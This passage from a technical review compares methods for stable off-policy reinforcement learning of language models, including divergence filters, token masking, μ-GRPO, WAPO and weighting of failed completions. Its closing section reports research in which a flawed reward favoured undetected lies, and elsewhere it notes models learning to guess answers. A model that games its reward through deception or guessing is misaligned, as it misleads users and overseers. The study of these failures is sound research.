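The stricter filter recovered most of the lost accuracy but eliminated nearly all of the time savings. Partial rollouts saved 10.7 GPU days without the filter and 1.1 with it. A filter based only on staleness, which allowed completions at most one step old, did worse than the filter based on how far the probabilities had moved. Training with the staleness filter gave 21.2 on AIME 2024 and took 26.6 GPU days.

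With even staler data, a filter may not be enough. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2-1.5B on GSM8K with completions up to 12 updates old. They dropped completions when the geometric mean of their token ratios exceeded a threshold, but training failed with thresholds of both 2 and 8. In one run, the filter dropped every completion, leaving nothing to learn from. The test was particularly hard because they also deliberately used hardware that increases training-inference mismatch.

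Huang and colleagues describe DeepSeek's rule of filtering only samples with negative advantage, but do not list it among the variants they tested. Because this rule keeps successful samples, it cannot empty a batch that contains any, so it would avoid the failure in which no data remained. We don't know whether it would have prevented the other collapses.

A divergence filter also depends on measuring the right divergence. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) describes a GRPO run with Qwen3-1.7B in which the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps. The average KL estimates stayed close to those of a stable run throughout. These estimates used old probabilities that the training software had recomputed, so they left out training-inference mismatch.

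When the ratio used the probabilities recorded by the generating software, the KL estimates rose noticeably, although the reward still fell to about 0.4. A filter based on those probabilities would have had a rise to detect, while one based on recomputed probabilities might have missed the problem entirely. However, these figures are batch averages, and individual completions could have crossed a threshold even while the average stayed flat.

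## Experiments that isolate the harmful updates

The divergence filter drops whole completions, so turning it on and off can't show which tokens in a failed completion are harmful. Two groups tried to identify the harmful tokens by leaving selected tokens out of the update. Tian and colleagues selected tokens by their position in a failed completion, and YSS and colleagues selected them by their probability. Their results seem to conflict over whether distance from the behaviour policy is a useful warning of collapse.

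### Masking parts of a failed completion

Tian and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 1,024 updates per batch. In this setting, tight clipping had made accuracy level off, while a clipping range of 0 to 5 had made it climb and then collapse. The average importance ratio of tokens in failed completions fell sharply in the runs that collapsed but stayed close to 1 in stable runs.

In these experiments, a trigger is a token whose completion has a negative advantage and whose own importance ratio has fallen below a threshold such as 10⁻⁴. With that threshold, if the behaviour policy gave a token in such a completion a probability of 0.20, the token becomes a trigger once the current policy gives it less than 0.00002.

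Here is an invented failed completion of six tokens, two of which are triggers. The last column is the product of the ratios of all earlier tokens. It shows how much less often the current policy would reach that point in the text.

| Token | Probability when written | Probability now | Token's ratio | Ratio of the text before it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 2 (trigger) | 0.20 | 0.00001 | 0.00005 | 0.9 |
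| 3 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.9 | 0.000045 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.00004 |
| 5 (trigger) | 0.30 | 0.000015 | 0.00005 | 0.00004 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.000000002 |

Tian and colleagues compared five runs, all with a clipping range of 0 to 5. The runs differed only in which tokens they masked (left out of the update) when a failed completion contained a trigger.

| What the run masked | Tokens masked in the example | Result |
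|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | Collapse |
| Only the triggers | 2, 5 | Collapse |
| Everything after the first trigger except other triggers | 3, 4, 6 | Stable |
| Everything after the first trigger | 3, 4, 5, 6 | Stable |
| The whole completion | All six | Stable |

It makes sense that masking only the triggers did not help, because GRPO multiplies each token's gradient by its ratio. In the example, the two triggers have weights of 0.00005 each, together less than 0.003% of the total, while the other four tokens have weights of 0.9 or 1. The third run is the most informative because training was stable even though it kept updating on the triggers and masked only the ordinary-looking tokens after them.

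The successful masks also removed far more of the penalty than the trigger mask did. Masking the same number of tokens elsewhere in failed completions would show whether position matters or whether any large reduction in the penalty is enough. None of the five runs did this, and all used the same model.

### Text the current policy no longer writes

Tian and colleagues attribute the result to GRPO leaving out the ratio of the preceding text, which is shown in the last column of the example. GRPO penalizes token 6 at full strength, although the current policy would reach it only about two-billionths as often as the behaviour policy did. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that several later variants also use only each token's own ratio.

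Clipping can't fill the gap because it uses the same token ratios. The ratios for tokens 3, 4 and 6 would all fall within even the usual range of 0.8 to 1.2. Tight clipping probably prevented collapse indirectly. It stops penalizing a token once its probability falls to 80% of its original value, so fewer tokens become triggers.

Tian and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the mismatch. It uses the chi-square divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, to compare how often the two policies reach each position in the text. If tokens after a trigger make up a share m of the data, and the current policy reaches them at most r times as often as the behaviour policy, the divergence is at least

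m(1 − r)² / r

With m = 0.01 and r = 0.0001, this is about 100, even if every token after the trigger has a ratio of 1. The bound shows that the data can badly misrepresent the current policy while the token ratios look normal. It doesn't show that training on those tokens lowers the reward; the evidence for that comes from the masking runs.

### The negative-advantage veto

Tian and colleagues built a method called μ-GRPO on this finding. It drops a failed completion if it contains even one trigger, a rule they call the negative-advantage veto. DeepSeek's filter averages over the completion, so it can miss a short stretch of very unlikely text that the veto would catch. μ-GRPO also keeps the loose clipping range and generates all its data in four large batches, with 1,024 updates on each.

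The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and total training time on four H200 GPUs. Standard GRPO made four updates per batch.

| Model | GRPO, 4 updates | GRPO, 1,024 updates | μ-GRPO | Hours, GRPO with 4 updates | Hours, μ-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.6% | 18.3% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 18.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3% | 41.8% | 48.0% | 23.7 | 18.1 |
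| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 29.5% | 25.5% | 29.7% | 20.5 | 12.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 50.3% | 41.2% | 48.2% | 58.2 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 7B | 66.1% | 60.2% | 68.6% | 61.9 | 51.3 |

μ-GRPO matched or slightly beat standard GRPO on four of the five models. The abstract gives a speed-up of about 2×, but the average in the table is 1.53×. The largest saving came on Qwen3-8B-Base, the one model that lost accuracy, and without it the average is about 1.35×. On a programming task, μ-GRPO cut training from 98.9 hours to 45.7, with accuracy of 38.6% against 39.3%.

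μ-GRPO is fast mainly because it generates the data in a few large batches. GRPO with 1,024 updates per batch was usually about as fast but much less accurate. The veto and the looser clipping recovered the accuracy. Tian and colleagues reported the best checkpoint of each run, so these results show peak accuracy and could miss a later decline.

The veto needed to remove only 0.2% to 4% of tokens on average over training, depending on the model. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it removed 15% during the first large batch and less than 0.4% during each later one. It removed no tokens in a run with four updates per batch, so these experiments provide little evidence about ordinary GRPO.

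Raising the trigger threshold, which drops more failures, made the results worse. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 48.0% with a threshold of 10⁻⁴, 46.4% with 0.01, and 45.2% with 0.1. Keeping part of each vetoed completion, by masking only the ordinary tokens after the first trigger, made little difference (47.9%). This was probably because there was little to keep, since the share of tokens each mask removed suggests that the first trigger came about an eighth of the way through a typical vetoed completion.

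Another test suggests that stale successful samples can also do harm. Removing the upper clipping bound of 5 lowered accuracy from 48.0% to 43.6%, even with the veto on. In the standard GRPO formula, this bound affects only tokens with positive advantages.

### Training on one class of token at a time

YSS and colleagues sorted tokens by probability instead of position. They trained SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, on competition mathematics problems from NuminaMath-LEAN, and let only one class of token contribute to each run. The "likely" and "unlikely" tokens in the table are the ones they call peaks and valleys.

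| Tokens in the update | What happened to the reward | What happened to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Likely tokens in successes | Levelled off early | Stayed stable, with falling entropy |
| Unlikely tokens in successes | Collapsed | Became random |
| Likely tokens in failures | Collapsed | Became random |
| Unlikely tokens in failures | Rose, then collapsed | Became repetitive or generic |

On Qwen3-4B, training on either of the two classes that produce random text again collapsed immediately. Training on unlikely tokens in failures stayed stable for longer, which YSS and colleagues think may be because this model starts with lower entropy.

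They then combined the classes in pairs. Training on all tokens in successes was stable and did about as well as DAPO, a variant of GRPO that sets its upper and lower clipping bounds separately. Training on only the unlikely tokens in successes had caused collapse, but training on them together with the likely ones did not. The single-class results therefore call for caution, because a class that is harmful alone may be harmless or even useful in a normal mixture.

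Training on all the tokens in failures raised the reward quickly, but the run later collapsed. Training on likely tokens from both successes and failures collapsed quickly, even though it included the only class of tokens that was stable when trained on alone. YSS and colleagues conclude that penalizing likely tokens is a plausible source of the worst instability.

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern by a different method in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained on successes and failures together and strengthened or weakened the updates on the most or least likely 20% of tokens. Stronger penalties on likely tokens raised entropy, and stronger penalties on unlikely ones lowered it. When they trained Qwen3-8B-Base on failures alone, its output turned into garbled characters. They attribute the garbling to probability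 moving from likely tokens to irrelevant ones, the same mechanism that the softmax algebra suggests.

However, Tang and colleagues also got better results by penalizing likely tokens more. Their method first doubles the penalty on the most likely 20% of tokens in failed completions, then returns it to normal over the first 200 steps. The extra penalty raised Qwen3-8B-Base's average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks from 50.8% to 53.2%. These runs made 16 updates per batch, so a temporary increase in the penalty can help at least when the data are only moderately stale.

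### Stricter clipping that did not help

If divergent tokens caused the damage, removing more of them should make training more stable. YSS and colleagues tested this by training SmolLM3-3B with DAPO under two lower clipping bounds on OTT-QA, a set of questions that require searching through tables and text. The stricter bound removed more of the penalties on tokens that had already become much less likely, but training collapsed and entropy did not fall. Stricter clipping also did not improve stability for Qwen3-4B with GRPO or for Gemma3-4B with DAPO.

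Their explanation is that a stricter bound removes the wrong penalties, mainly those on unlikely tokens, and leaves the ones on likely tokens, which should raise entropy.

The paper is inconsistent about which runs had the stricter bound. The main text describes lower values of the setting as stricter, but a graph caption in the appendix describes higher values as stricter. If a graph's labels are swapped, its result would mean the opposite. These runs therefore deserve less weight than the single-class runs, which don't have this problem.

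### Training on successes alone

Because training on successes was stable, YSS and colleagues proposed Winner Advantage Policy Optimization (WAPO), which drops every completion whose advantage is not positive. It is like a divergence filter with a threshold low enough to drop every failure. WAPO still subtracts the group's mean reward, so with rewards of 0 and 1, a success counts for less on an easy prompt.

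Removing negative-advantage completions changes the update substantially. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* found that the gradient from these completions is much more closely aligned with the final update than the gradient from positive-advantage ones.

YSS and colleagues compared WAPO with GRPO, DAPO and GSPO, a variant that uses the geometric mean of a completion's token ratios as a single ratio for the whole completion. HotpotQA, like OTT-QA, requires the model to search before answering. The scores are percentages from the best checkpoint, and an asterisk marks a run that collapsed.

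| Dataset | Model | DAPO | GRPO | GSPO | WAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTT-QA | Qwen3-4B | no score* | 20.7 | 27.6 | 37.4 |
| OTT-QA | SmolLM3-3B | 32.6 | 31.3 | 11.8 | 29.6 |
| OTT-QA | Gemma3-4B | 4.7 | 6.6 | 10.5 | 13.7 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3-4B | 16.6* | 30.7 | 41.3 | 45.8 |
| HotpotQA | SmolLM3-3B | 42.0* | 42.4 | 38.7 | 43.6 |
| HotpotQA | Gemma3-4B | 19.7* | 21.1 | 24.4 | 34.9 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 78.0 | 79.5 | 78.6 | 78.9 |
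| MATH-500 | SmolLM3-3B | 75.7 | 75.0 | 75.9 | 74.9 |
| MATH-500 | Gemma3-4B | 66.5* | 67.2 | 66.9 | 66.9 |
| NuminaMath | Qwen3-4B | 63.0 | 64.8 | 65.2 | 62.0 |
| NuminaMath | SmolLM3-3B | 58.8 | 58.0 | 58.4 | 57.6 |
| NuminaMath | Gemma3-4B | 42.7* | 43.4* | 44.3 | 42.8 |

DAPO collapsed in six of the twelve settings and GRPO in one, while GSPO and WAPO never did. WAPO had the best score in five of the six search settings and in none of the six mathematics settings. On mathematics it mostly trailed by small margins, but the gap was wider on AIME 2025, a competition outside the training data, where Qwen3-4B scored 38.4% with WAPO and 45.1% with GRPO.

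The GRPO baseline also differs somewhat from the usual setup. YSS and colleagues found that GRPO worked best with ε = 9, which puts the lower end of the clipping range at −8. An importance ratio can't be negative, so clipping never blocked an update against a failed completion. GSPO, with a normal clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, trained on failures without collapsing, so stability here did not require dropping every failure.

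Tang and colleagues got much worse results when training on successes alone. The reward of Qwen3-8B-Base dropped sharply and recovered only as the model learned to guess answers without working them out. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 lost reasoning ability. The training objective may explain part of the conflict, since Tang and colleagues gave every success the same weight, however easy the prompt. When YSS and colleagues tried an earlier method of this kind, it levelled off below WAPO. Another success-only method, which gives short and long completions equal weight, eventually produced very terse answers.

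### Failures and the gap between the two programs

Training on failures can also make the data more off-policy. Tang and colleagues found a larger training-inference mismatch when training included failures than when it used only successes, and the mismatch grew further when they increased the weight on failures.

This could create a feedback loop. Penalizing failures widens the mismatch, which makes new completions more off-policy, and some of those completions will also be failures. Tang and colleagues warn that persistently heavy weights on failures may lead to instability, so their method reduces the extra penalty over time.

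But the wider gap could be a side effect of higher entropy. The two programs agree closely on tokens the model is nearly certain of. Training on failures keeps entropy higher, so there are fewer such tokens, and the average difference would grow even if the errors in the logits did not. The measurements don't distinguish between these explanations.

### When correct answers lose probability

Training on incorrect completions can do harm even when they are close to what the current policy would write. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured how a single GRPO update changes the log-probability of the correct completions in its own batch. They generated eight completions for each question, kept the question if some were right and some wrong, and made one update. They reset the model before the next question.

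On many questions, the updates barely raised the probability of the correct completions or even lowered it, an effect called lazy likelihood displacement. Repeating the updates without the incorrect completions made the gains several times larger on many of the affected questions, but smaller on a few questions.

The problem was greatest when a wrong completion was nearly right. In one example, a model had to count the odd prime numbers below 30. The failed completion listed the primes correctly, but its list of odd numbers stopped at 27, so it missed 29 and answered 8 instead of 9. Penalizing this completion also discourages words such as "odd" and "prime", which the correct solution needs. The effect spreads through shared weights, and they prove that it grows with the similarity between the model's internal representations of the wrong and correct completions.

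Deng and colleagues responded by weakening the penalty on the tokens that do the most harm to correct completions. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B then averaged 41.9% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 41.1% for GRPO and 39.8% for training without failures. The differences are small, but they suggest failures were useful overall. A divergence filter would not prevent this harm to correct completions, because it keeps the failures that resemble the current policy's output.

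Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) connect displacement with collapse in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*. They trained Qwen2.5 models to answer questions with a search engine, making only two updates per batch. In one run, the probability of correct completions began to fall at around step 60 while the reward was still rising. After step 120, this probability fell sharply and the gradients grew, and then the reward collapsed. The model started producing random, nonsensical tokens before the collapse was complete.

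By step 140, about 60% of failed completions began with a search that found the same documents as a successful completion did, so training kept penalizing good searches for later mistakes. The model also gave lower probabilities to its own text after reading search results, which it had not written. This resembles the problem of an unlikely prefix, but importance ratios would not reveal it because they don't include the text the search engine returns.

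To prevent the collapse, Deng and colleagues added a penalty that applies when a completion with a zero or positive advantage loses probability. Plain GRPO collapsed within 300 steps on all four models, but none of the runs with the full penalty did. A penalty one twentieth as strong only delayed the collapse, from about step 200 to step 220. With the penalty, Qwen2.5-7B-Base averaged 48.0% accuracy on seven question-answering datasets, compared with 35.0% for the best checkpoint of an earlier GRPO run before it collapsed.

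These runs kept all their failed samples and still avoided collapse. They are weaker evidence that displacement caused the original collapse, because a penalty on losing probability also limits how far the policy can move in general.

### Can both accounts be right?

Tian and colleagues use extreme distance from the behaviour policy to decide which completions to drop, while YSS and colleagues say that this distance does not predict stability. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because both groups found that training still collapsed when they removed penalties on only the most divergent tokens. The masks that worked for Tian and colleagues removed the tokens that followed a divergent token.

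Both findings would make sense if the damage comes from penalizing tokens that are likely after an unlikely prefix, as in the earlier example of a wrong answer in French. Clipping would stop the penalty on the unlikely first word once its ratio had fallen far enough, but not the penalty on the predictable words after it. The unlikely first word would still be a good sign that a sample is harmful, even though penalizing that word would not cause the damage.

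Neither paper tests this inference. Tian and colleagues did not sort the tokens after a trigger by probability. A ratio near 1 means only that a token's probability has hardly changed, and a token whose probability stayed at 0.01 is still unlikely. YSS and colleagues did not record whether the harmful tokens came after an unlikely prefix.

We would also need to explain why penalties on likely tokens do little harm in most training runs. One possible reason is that successes contain many of the same tokens. In the group with three successes at an advantage of +1.73 and nine failures at −0.58, if all 12 completions are equally long and share a token in the same context, the updates to that token cancel out. But after a prefix that the current policy no longer writes, there may be no success in the same context to offset the penalty.

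The main difficulty is that YSS and colleagues saw collapse with only four updates per batch, whereas Tian and colleagues found no trigger in any completion when they made the same number of updates. The two setups differ in many ways. For example, YSS and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher, so their policies may have moved further. Alternatively, penalizing likely tokens may be able to cause collapse after any prefix, and very stale data may just make collapse more likely.

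A fairly simple experiment could help settle this by repeating the runs with 1,024 updates per batch, sorting the tokens after each trigger into likely and unlikely ones, and masking one class at a time. If the inference is right, masking the likely tokens should prevent the collapse, and masking the unlikely ones should not.

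## What dropping negative-advantage completions costs

Training on successes alone can be stable, as it was in WAPO's runs, but still produce a weaker model. Researchers disagree about how much a model learns from its failures. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) describes one conjecture that failures add little on long reasoning tasks, and an opposing one, from work on human preferences, that penalizing bad answers shifts probability to good ones faster than imitating the good ones does.

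Most experiments on this question remove every failure, while the divergence filter removes only those far from the current policy. The filter should therefore usually do less harm than these experiments suggest, at least with a loose threshold.

### Fixed solutions from Llama 3

Le Roux and colleagues published the first experiments on TOPR in March 2025. Llama 3 8B generated 16 solutions to each of the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The model then trained once on this fixed set, which became more off-policy as the model changed.

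Plain REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed. By the end, most of its answers to test problems were invalid because they lacked the phrase "The answer is". PPO stopped improving because most of the data soon fell outside its clipping range. DPO did better than either but ended well below TOPR, which gives a failed completion less weight as the current policy becomes less likely to generate it.

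Training on successes alone was stable but produced a substantially less accurate model than TOPR, which also trains on failures. The failures helped most on hard problems, since the model trained with TOPR had fewer test problems for which it found few or no correct answers. On MATH, TOPR almost doubled the base model's accuracy.

Like a divergence filter, TOPR gives almost no weight to failures far from the current policy. Most of its advantage over training on successes alone therefore probably came from failures that were still close to the current policy, which a divergence filter would keep.

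TOPR's cap on the importance ratio mattered less. Ordinary importance sampling, which has no cap, performed as well as TOPR in the standard setup. That setup limited the size of each update, and only about a third of the completions were failures. When Le Roux and colleagues raised the limit a hundredfold and the share of failures to 60%, ordinary importance sampling increased the share of bad solutions from 12% in the base model to 31%, while TOPR still improved on the base model.

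### How much weight the failures should get

Le Roux and colleagues also varied the balance between successes and failures. With rewards of +1 and −1 and a baseline b, each success has a weight of 1 − b and each failure a weight of 1 + b. If a fraction p of the completions succeed, the successes' share of the total weight is

p(1 − b) / [ p(1 − b) + (1 − p)(1 + b) ]

Suppose half the completions succeed, and the reward is +1 for success and −1 for failure. With a baseline of 0, the successes get 50% of the weight. Raising the baseline to 0.7 makes the advantages +0.3 and −1.7, which reduces the successes' share to 15%.

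The TOPR paper tested many baseline values on two datasets of 50,000 completions each, one with 10% successes and the other with 50%. On both datasets, TOPR was most accurate when successes had about 10–20% of the weight, and accuracy fell markedly once their share passed 50%. The best share on MATH was also around 10–20%.

Using the mean reward, 2p − 1, as the baseline always gives successes half the total weight. This is the usual baseline, and GRPO uses it, but the best baseline in these experiments was higher.

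Changing the data worked slightly better than changing the baseline. In one experiment over several rounds, the model generated 64 solutions per problem. The dataset included only the first correct solution to each problem, and randomly chosen incorrect solutions made up the rest. Accuracy on GSM8K reached 79.6%, compared with 75.4% with uniform sampling. The method worked less well in the early rounds on MATH, where correct solutions were scarce.

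### Moving the baseline without any correction

Arnal and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the baseline. Their algorithm, AsymRE, doesn't use importance ratios, so nothing reduces the weight on a failed completion as it becomes less likely.

The first test was a bandit problem, in which a policy repeatedly chooses one of 100 options, called arms. Each arm's expected reward was a random number between 0 and 1, and the behaviour policy's average reward was about 0.54. The final policy kept many arms when the baseline was below this average, but only one once the baseline reached it, as the theory predicts. The remaining arm wasn't the best one, and no baseline produced an average reward above about 0.89, although the best arm's expected reward was 0.999.

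A policy with several arms left can improve further with new data, so Arnal and colleagues ran 40 rounds of 500 updates, collecting new data from the latest policy each round. With baselines at or above the critical value, about 0.5405, the policy stopped improving after the first round. Baselines just below it, such as 0.525 and 0.54, did well in the first round but ended worse than baselines of 0.5 or lower. The baseline that looks best after one round can therefore be a poor choice for a longer run.

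The language-model experiments trained Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, sampling eight completions per problem and updating the behaviour policy's weights every 250 updates of the trained model. The baseline was the mean reward of each problem's completions plus a shift between −0.5 and +0.3. Training accuracy improved as the shift rose towards zero, and test accuracy did too, though less clearly. At zero, accuracy collapsed near the end of the run, and with positive shifts it collapsed earlier. In a further comparison, all seven runs with no shift collapsed, while a shift of −0.1 kept training stable. Qwen2.5-3B gave similar results.

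These runs do not support dropping every failure. Accuracy improved as failures were weighted more heavily, until the weight became slightly too high. A shift of −0.1 also differs from a filter. If half the completions succeed, the shift changes the advantages from +1 and −1 to +1.1 and −0.9. If all eight fail, each gets an advantage of +0.1, so the update slightly reinforces wrong answers. That reinforcement keeps the current policy close to the behaviour policy, whereas a filter only removes the penalty on failures.

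Sakhi and colleagues also found that shifting the group-centred advantages upward made off-policy training more robust. Their method, like AsymRE, uses no importance ratios.

### Failures the model has just written

The effect of dropping failures is easier to calculate when completions are sampled from the current model. The gradient of the log-probability then averages to zero, so the average updates from successes and failures point in the same direction. With GRPO's advantages and a success rate of p on a prompt, successes contribute a fraction 1 − p of the average update and failures contribute p. Dropping the failures therefore shrinks the average update by a quarter when a quarter of the completions succeed, and by nine tenths when nine tenths succeed.

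The calculation covers only the average of a single update. Individual updates are also noisy, and this noise affects diversity. Suppose a model solves a problem by two equally good methods and uses each half the time. If one batch happens to contain more solutions of the first kind, reinforcing every success makes that method more likely, and the next batch will probably contain even more of it. Over many batches, this can eliminate the second method.

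*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains theoretically how this kind of training narrows the range of correct solutions. It attributes this narrowing to two biases in training: what solutions it selects and how strongly it reinforces them.

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, measured how dropping correct or incorrect answers from training affects diversity. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, using only the model's correct answers in one run and only its incorrect answers in another. They generated each batch fresh and used it for four updates. After training, they generated 256 answers to each test problem to estimate Pass@k, the percentage chance that at least one of k answers is correct.

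| Training | MATH, k = 1 | MATH, k = 256 | AIME 2025, k = 1 | AIME 2025, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, with successes at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

With one answer per problem, training only on successes looks fine and gets the best score on AIME. With 256 answers per problem, it does worse than the untrained model on both MATH and AIME. The MATH result is more reliable, because AIME has only 30 problems and the two models differ by just one of them.

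Training on failures alone nearly matched GRPO at k = 1. This is less surprising given the calculation above, because the model already solved most MATH problems, and at high success rates failures supply most of the average update. Zhu and colleagues add that, with fresh data, penalties for a mistake stop once the model no longer makes it, which protects what the model already knows.

Dropping failures did more harm to Qwen3-4B, which was trained with its extended reasoning mode off. Training on failures alone raised its MATH accuracy to 94.0%, about the same as GRPO's 93.9% and close to the original model's 94.5% with extended reasoning on. Training on successes alone did not improve the model and made Pass@k significantly worse on two of the three tests.

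Tang and colleagues later found that training on failures alone does not work well for every model. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it only matched DAPO at Pass@32, and with two other models it damaged reasoning. But they agree with Zhu and colleagues about diversity. Models trained on failures alone produced the most phrases that had not appeared in earlier completions, while models trained on successes alone produced the fewest.

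### Comparing the best balances

We can compare the four experiments by calculating the share of the weight on successes in each one's best setting.

| Experiment | What limits repeated penalties | Successes' share of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Le Roux and colleagues | Weight fades as a failure becomes unlikely | 10–20% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Fresh completions every four updates | 15–24% |
| Tang and colleagues | Clipping | 33% |
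| Arnal and colleagues | Nothing, for 250 updates at a time | 55% |

The range for Zhu and colleagues is based on an assumed success rate of 63% to 76%, which matches the model's accuracy on MATH before and after training. They reported only one weighting, so a different one might have worked better. Tang and colleagues multiplied the advantages of successes or failures by factors from 0.2 to 5, and got the best validation results when successes had half the weight of failures. The figure for Arnal and colleagues applies to a problem that the model solves half the time.

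Emphasising failures worked better in the three experiments that had some protection against repeated penalties, while emphasising successes worked slightly better in the one without it. This would explain the conflicting advice about baselines. Failures seem to deserve more weight than GRPO's equal split gives them, provided that something stops the penalties in time. However, the experiments differ in many other ways, and none of the later ones repeated the TOPR experiment.

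Some later results support parts of it. When Tang and colleagues tested Zhu and colleagues' weighting against DAPO, average scores rose by 0.8 to 1.2 points on all three models, which is about the size of the reported uncertainties. Later work only partly supports the finding that training on successes alone is stable but weaker. It wasn't always stable in Tang and colleagues' runs, and it usually gave the best results in WAPO's search experiments.

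### Small models trained on positive advantages

Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?* that negative feedback is essential. They trained three small instruction-tuned models on 1,800 GSM8K problems, with eight fresh completions per problem. In one version of GRPO, they set every negative advantage to zero. The table gives average accuracy on five English mathematics tests.

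| Model | Before training | GRPO | Positive advantages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 19.8% | 25.6% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 17.2% | 20.1% | 19.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 32.8% | 37.3% | 35.7% |

The paper gives 13.4% for Llama before training, but the five scores it lists average 17.2%.

Only the smallest model's results strongly support the conclusion. Its reward and answer length collapsed within 20 steps, and it ended up worse than before training. The two larger models kept most of GRPO's improvement. Llama's 0.3-point difference is smaller than the change one extra correct answer would make on the smallest test. On science and technology questions, the 1.5B model did slightly better without negative advantages, at 46.7% against 45.7%.

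The average may not reflect a change in how a model reaches its answers. On Countdown, the models trained on positive advantages alone answered immediately, without any working. Models trained with GRPO tried a combination, checked it and started again if it failed. The larger models' answers also became gradually shorter during training on positive advantages alone, and their rewards stopped rising.

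The reward may have encouraged guessing. A correct answer earned 1 point, and following the required format earned another 0.1. Suppose all eight answers to a problem are wrong but four have the right format. GRPO's normalization gives those four an advantage of +1, as much as a correct answer gets when half the group succeeds. Training can therefore reinforce short, well-formatted guesses on hard problems. GRPO would penalize the same guesses on easier problems, but training only on positive advantages would not.

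Carrino and colleagues also removed clipping and importance ratios but kept the negative advantages. Training stayed stable, and average accuracy on the English tests was slightly higher than with GRPO for all three models. Keeping the negative-advantage completions therefore did no visible damage when the completions were fresh.

### Why successes are sometimes enough

The effect depends on the starting model. In Tang and colleagues' runs, training on successes alone harmed the reasoning of two models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on the same data, though less than it did when trained on both successes and failures. Model size doesn't explain this pattern, since models with 3 or 4 billion parameters did well with WAPO.

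In the experiments of Carrino and colleagues, the 0.5B model that collapsed when trained only on successes had started at 41.5% on GSM8K, while the Llama model that didn't collapse had started at 37.9%. This weakens the explanation that training only on successes fails when the task is so hard that the model rarely succeeds.

The content of the failures may matter more. Training on a failed search can penalize the good queries in it, which could be why WAPO did best on search tasks and slightly trailed on mathematics. When a mathematics problem has a short answer, a failed completion may be the only evidence that guessing is a bad strategy.

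The methods also weight successes differently. WAPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so problems the model always solves don't affect the update. Zhu and colleagues rewarded every correct answer equally, so their model kept training on problems it had already mastered, and random differences between batches could keep narrowing its range of solutions. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because the 0.5B model collapsed even though its training subtracted the mean.

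The comparison also depends on how long the models are trained. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, training on successes alone raised accuracy quickly but then levelled off, and the other methods overtook it, so a short run would have made it look better. WAPO's published scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, which could also hide a later decline.

Whether dropping failed completions works better than keeping them can depend on the metric. Dropping them may do little harm if a developer needs one good answer per question. It does more harm if the model will generate many candidates for a program to check, or if training will continue, because later rounds can reinforce only solutions that the model still produces.

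### When failures are the most reliable data

Dropping failures should do the most harm when a checker can detect wrong answers but can't confirm right ones. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studies this case. For example, a program that fails a test is certainly wrong, but one that passes every available test may still contain a bug.

The divergence filter suits such a task poorly because it keeps every completion that passes, including the faulty ones, and discards some of the failures, which are the only completions with reliable labels. The paper's method trains on the failures instead and only counts the completions that passed. The count shows whether the model has produced plausible alternatives that could take up the probability the failures lose. If there are none, penalizing the failures might just move probability to other wrong answers.

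### A filter that changed what the model learned

Excluding completions can also change a model's behaviour in ways that have little to do with stability. One example comes from an experiment on recontextualization, a technique in which a model writes completions under one prompt and trains on them under another. The model might write completions under instructions to be honest, then train on them under instructions to lie. The aim is to teach it to behave well even when prompted to misbehave.

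The original work on recontextualization tested it with a deliberately flawed reward. A lie detector caught only 70% of deceptive answers, and the reward model learned to score undetected lies above truthful answers. Llama 3.1 8B was trained on this reward with GRPO for about 300 steps. The runs with recontextualization produced fewer deceptive answers than ordinary training and scored higher on a corrected reward that gave no credit for deception.

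The researchers later found that clipping had affected the result. The importance ratios often fell outside GRPO's clipping range, so many completions contributed nothing to the update. Artificially producing similar ratios in ordinary training gave comparable results. Random prompts unrelated to honesty also worked about as well. The researchers now recommend a different importance ratio for this kind of training.

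Changing the prompt can easily cause clipping to block an update before the weights have changed. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.10 under the honest prompt and 0.05 under the lying prompt. The ratio of the lying-prompt probability to the honest-prompt probability starts at 0.5, so clipping blocks any penalty on the token. If the probabilities are swapped, the ratio starts at 2 and clipping blocks any reward. If both probabilities were computed under the lying prompt, the ratio would start at 1 and clipping would initially block neither.

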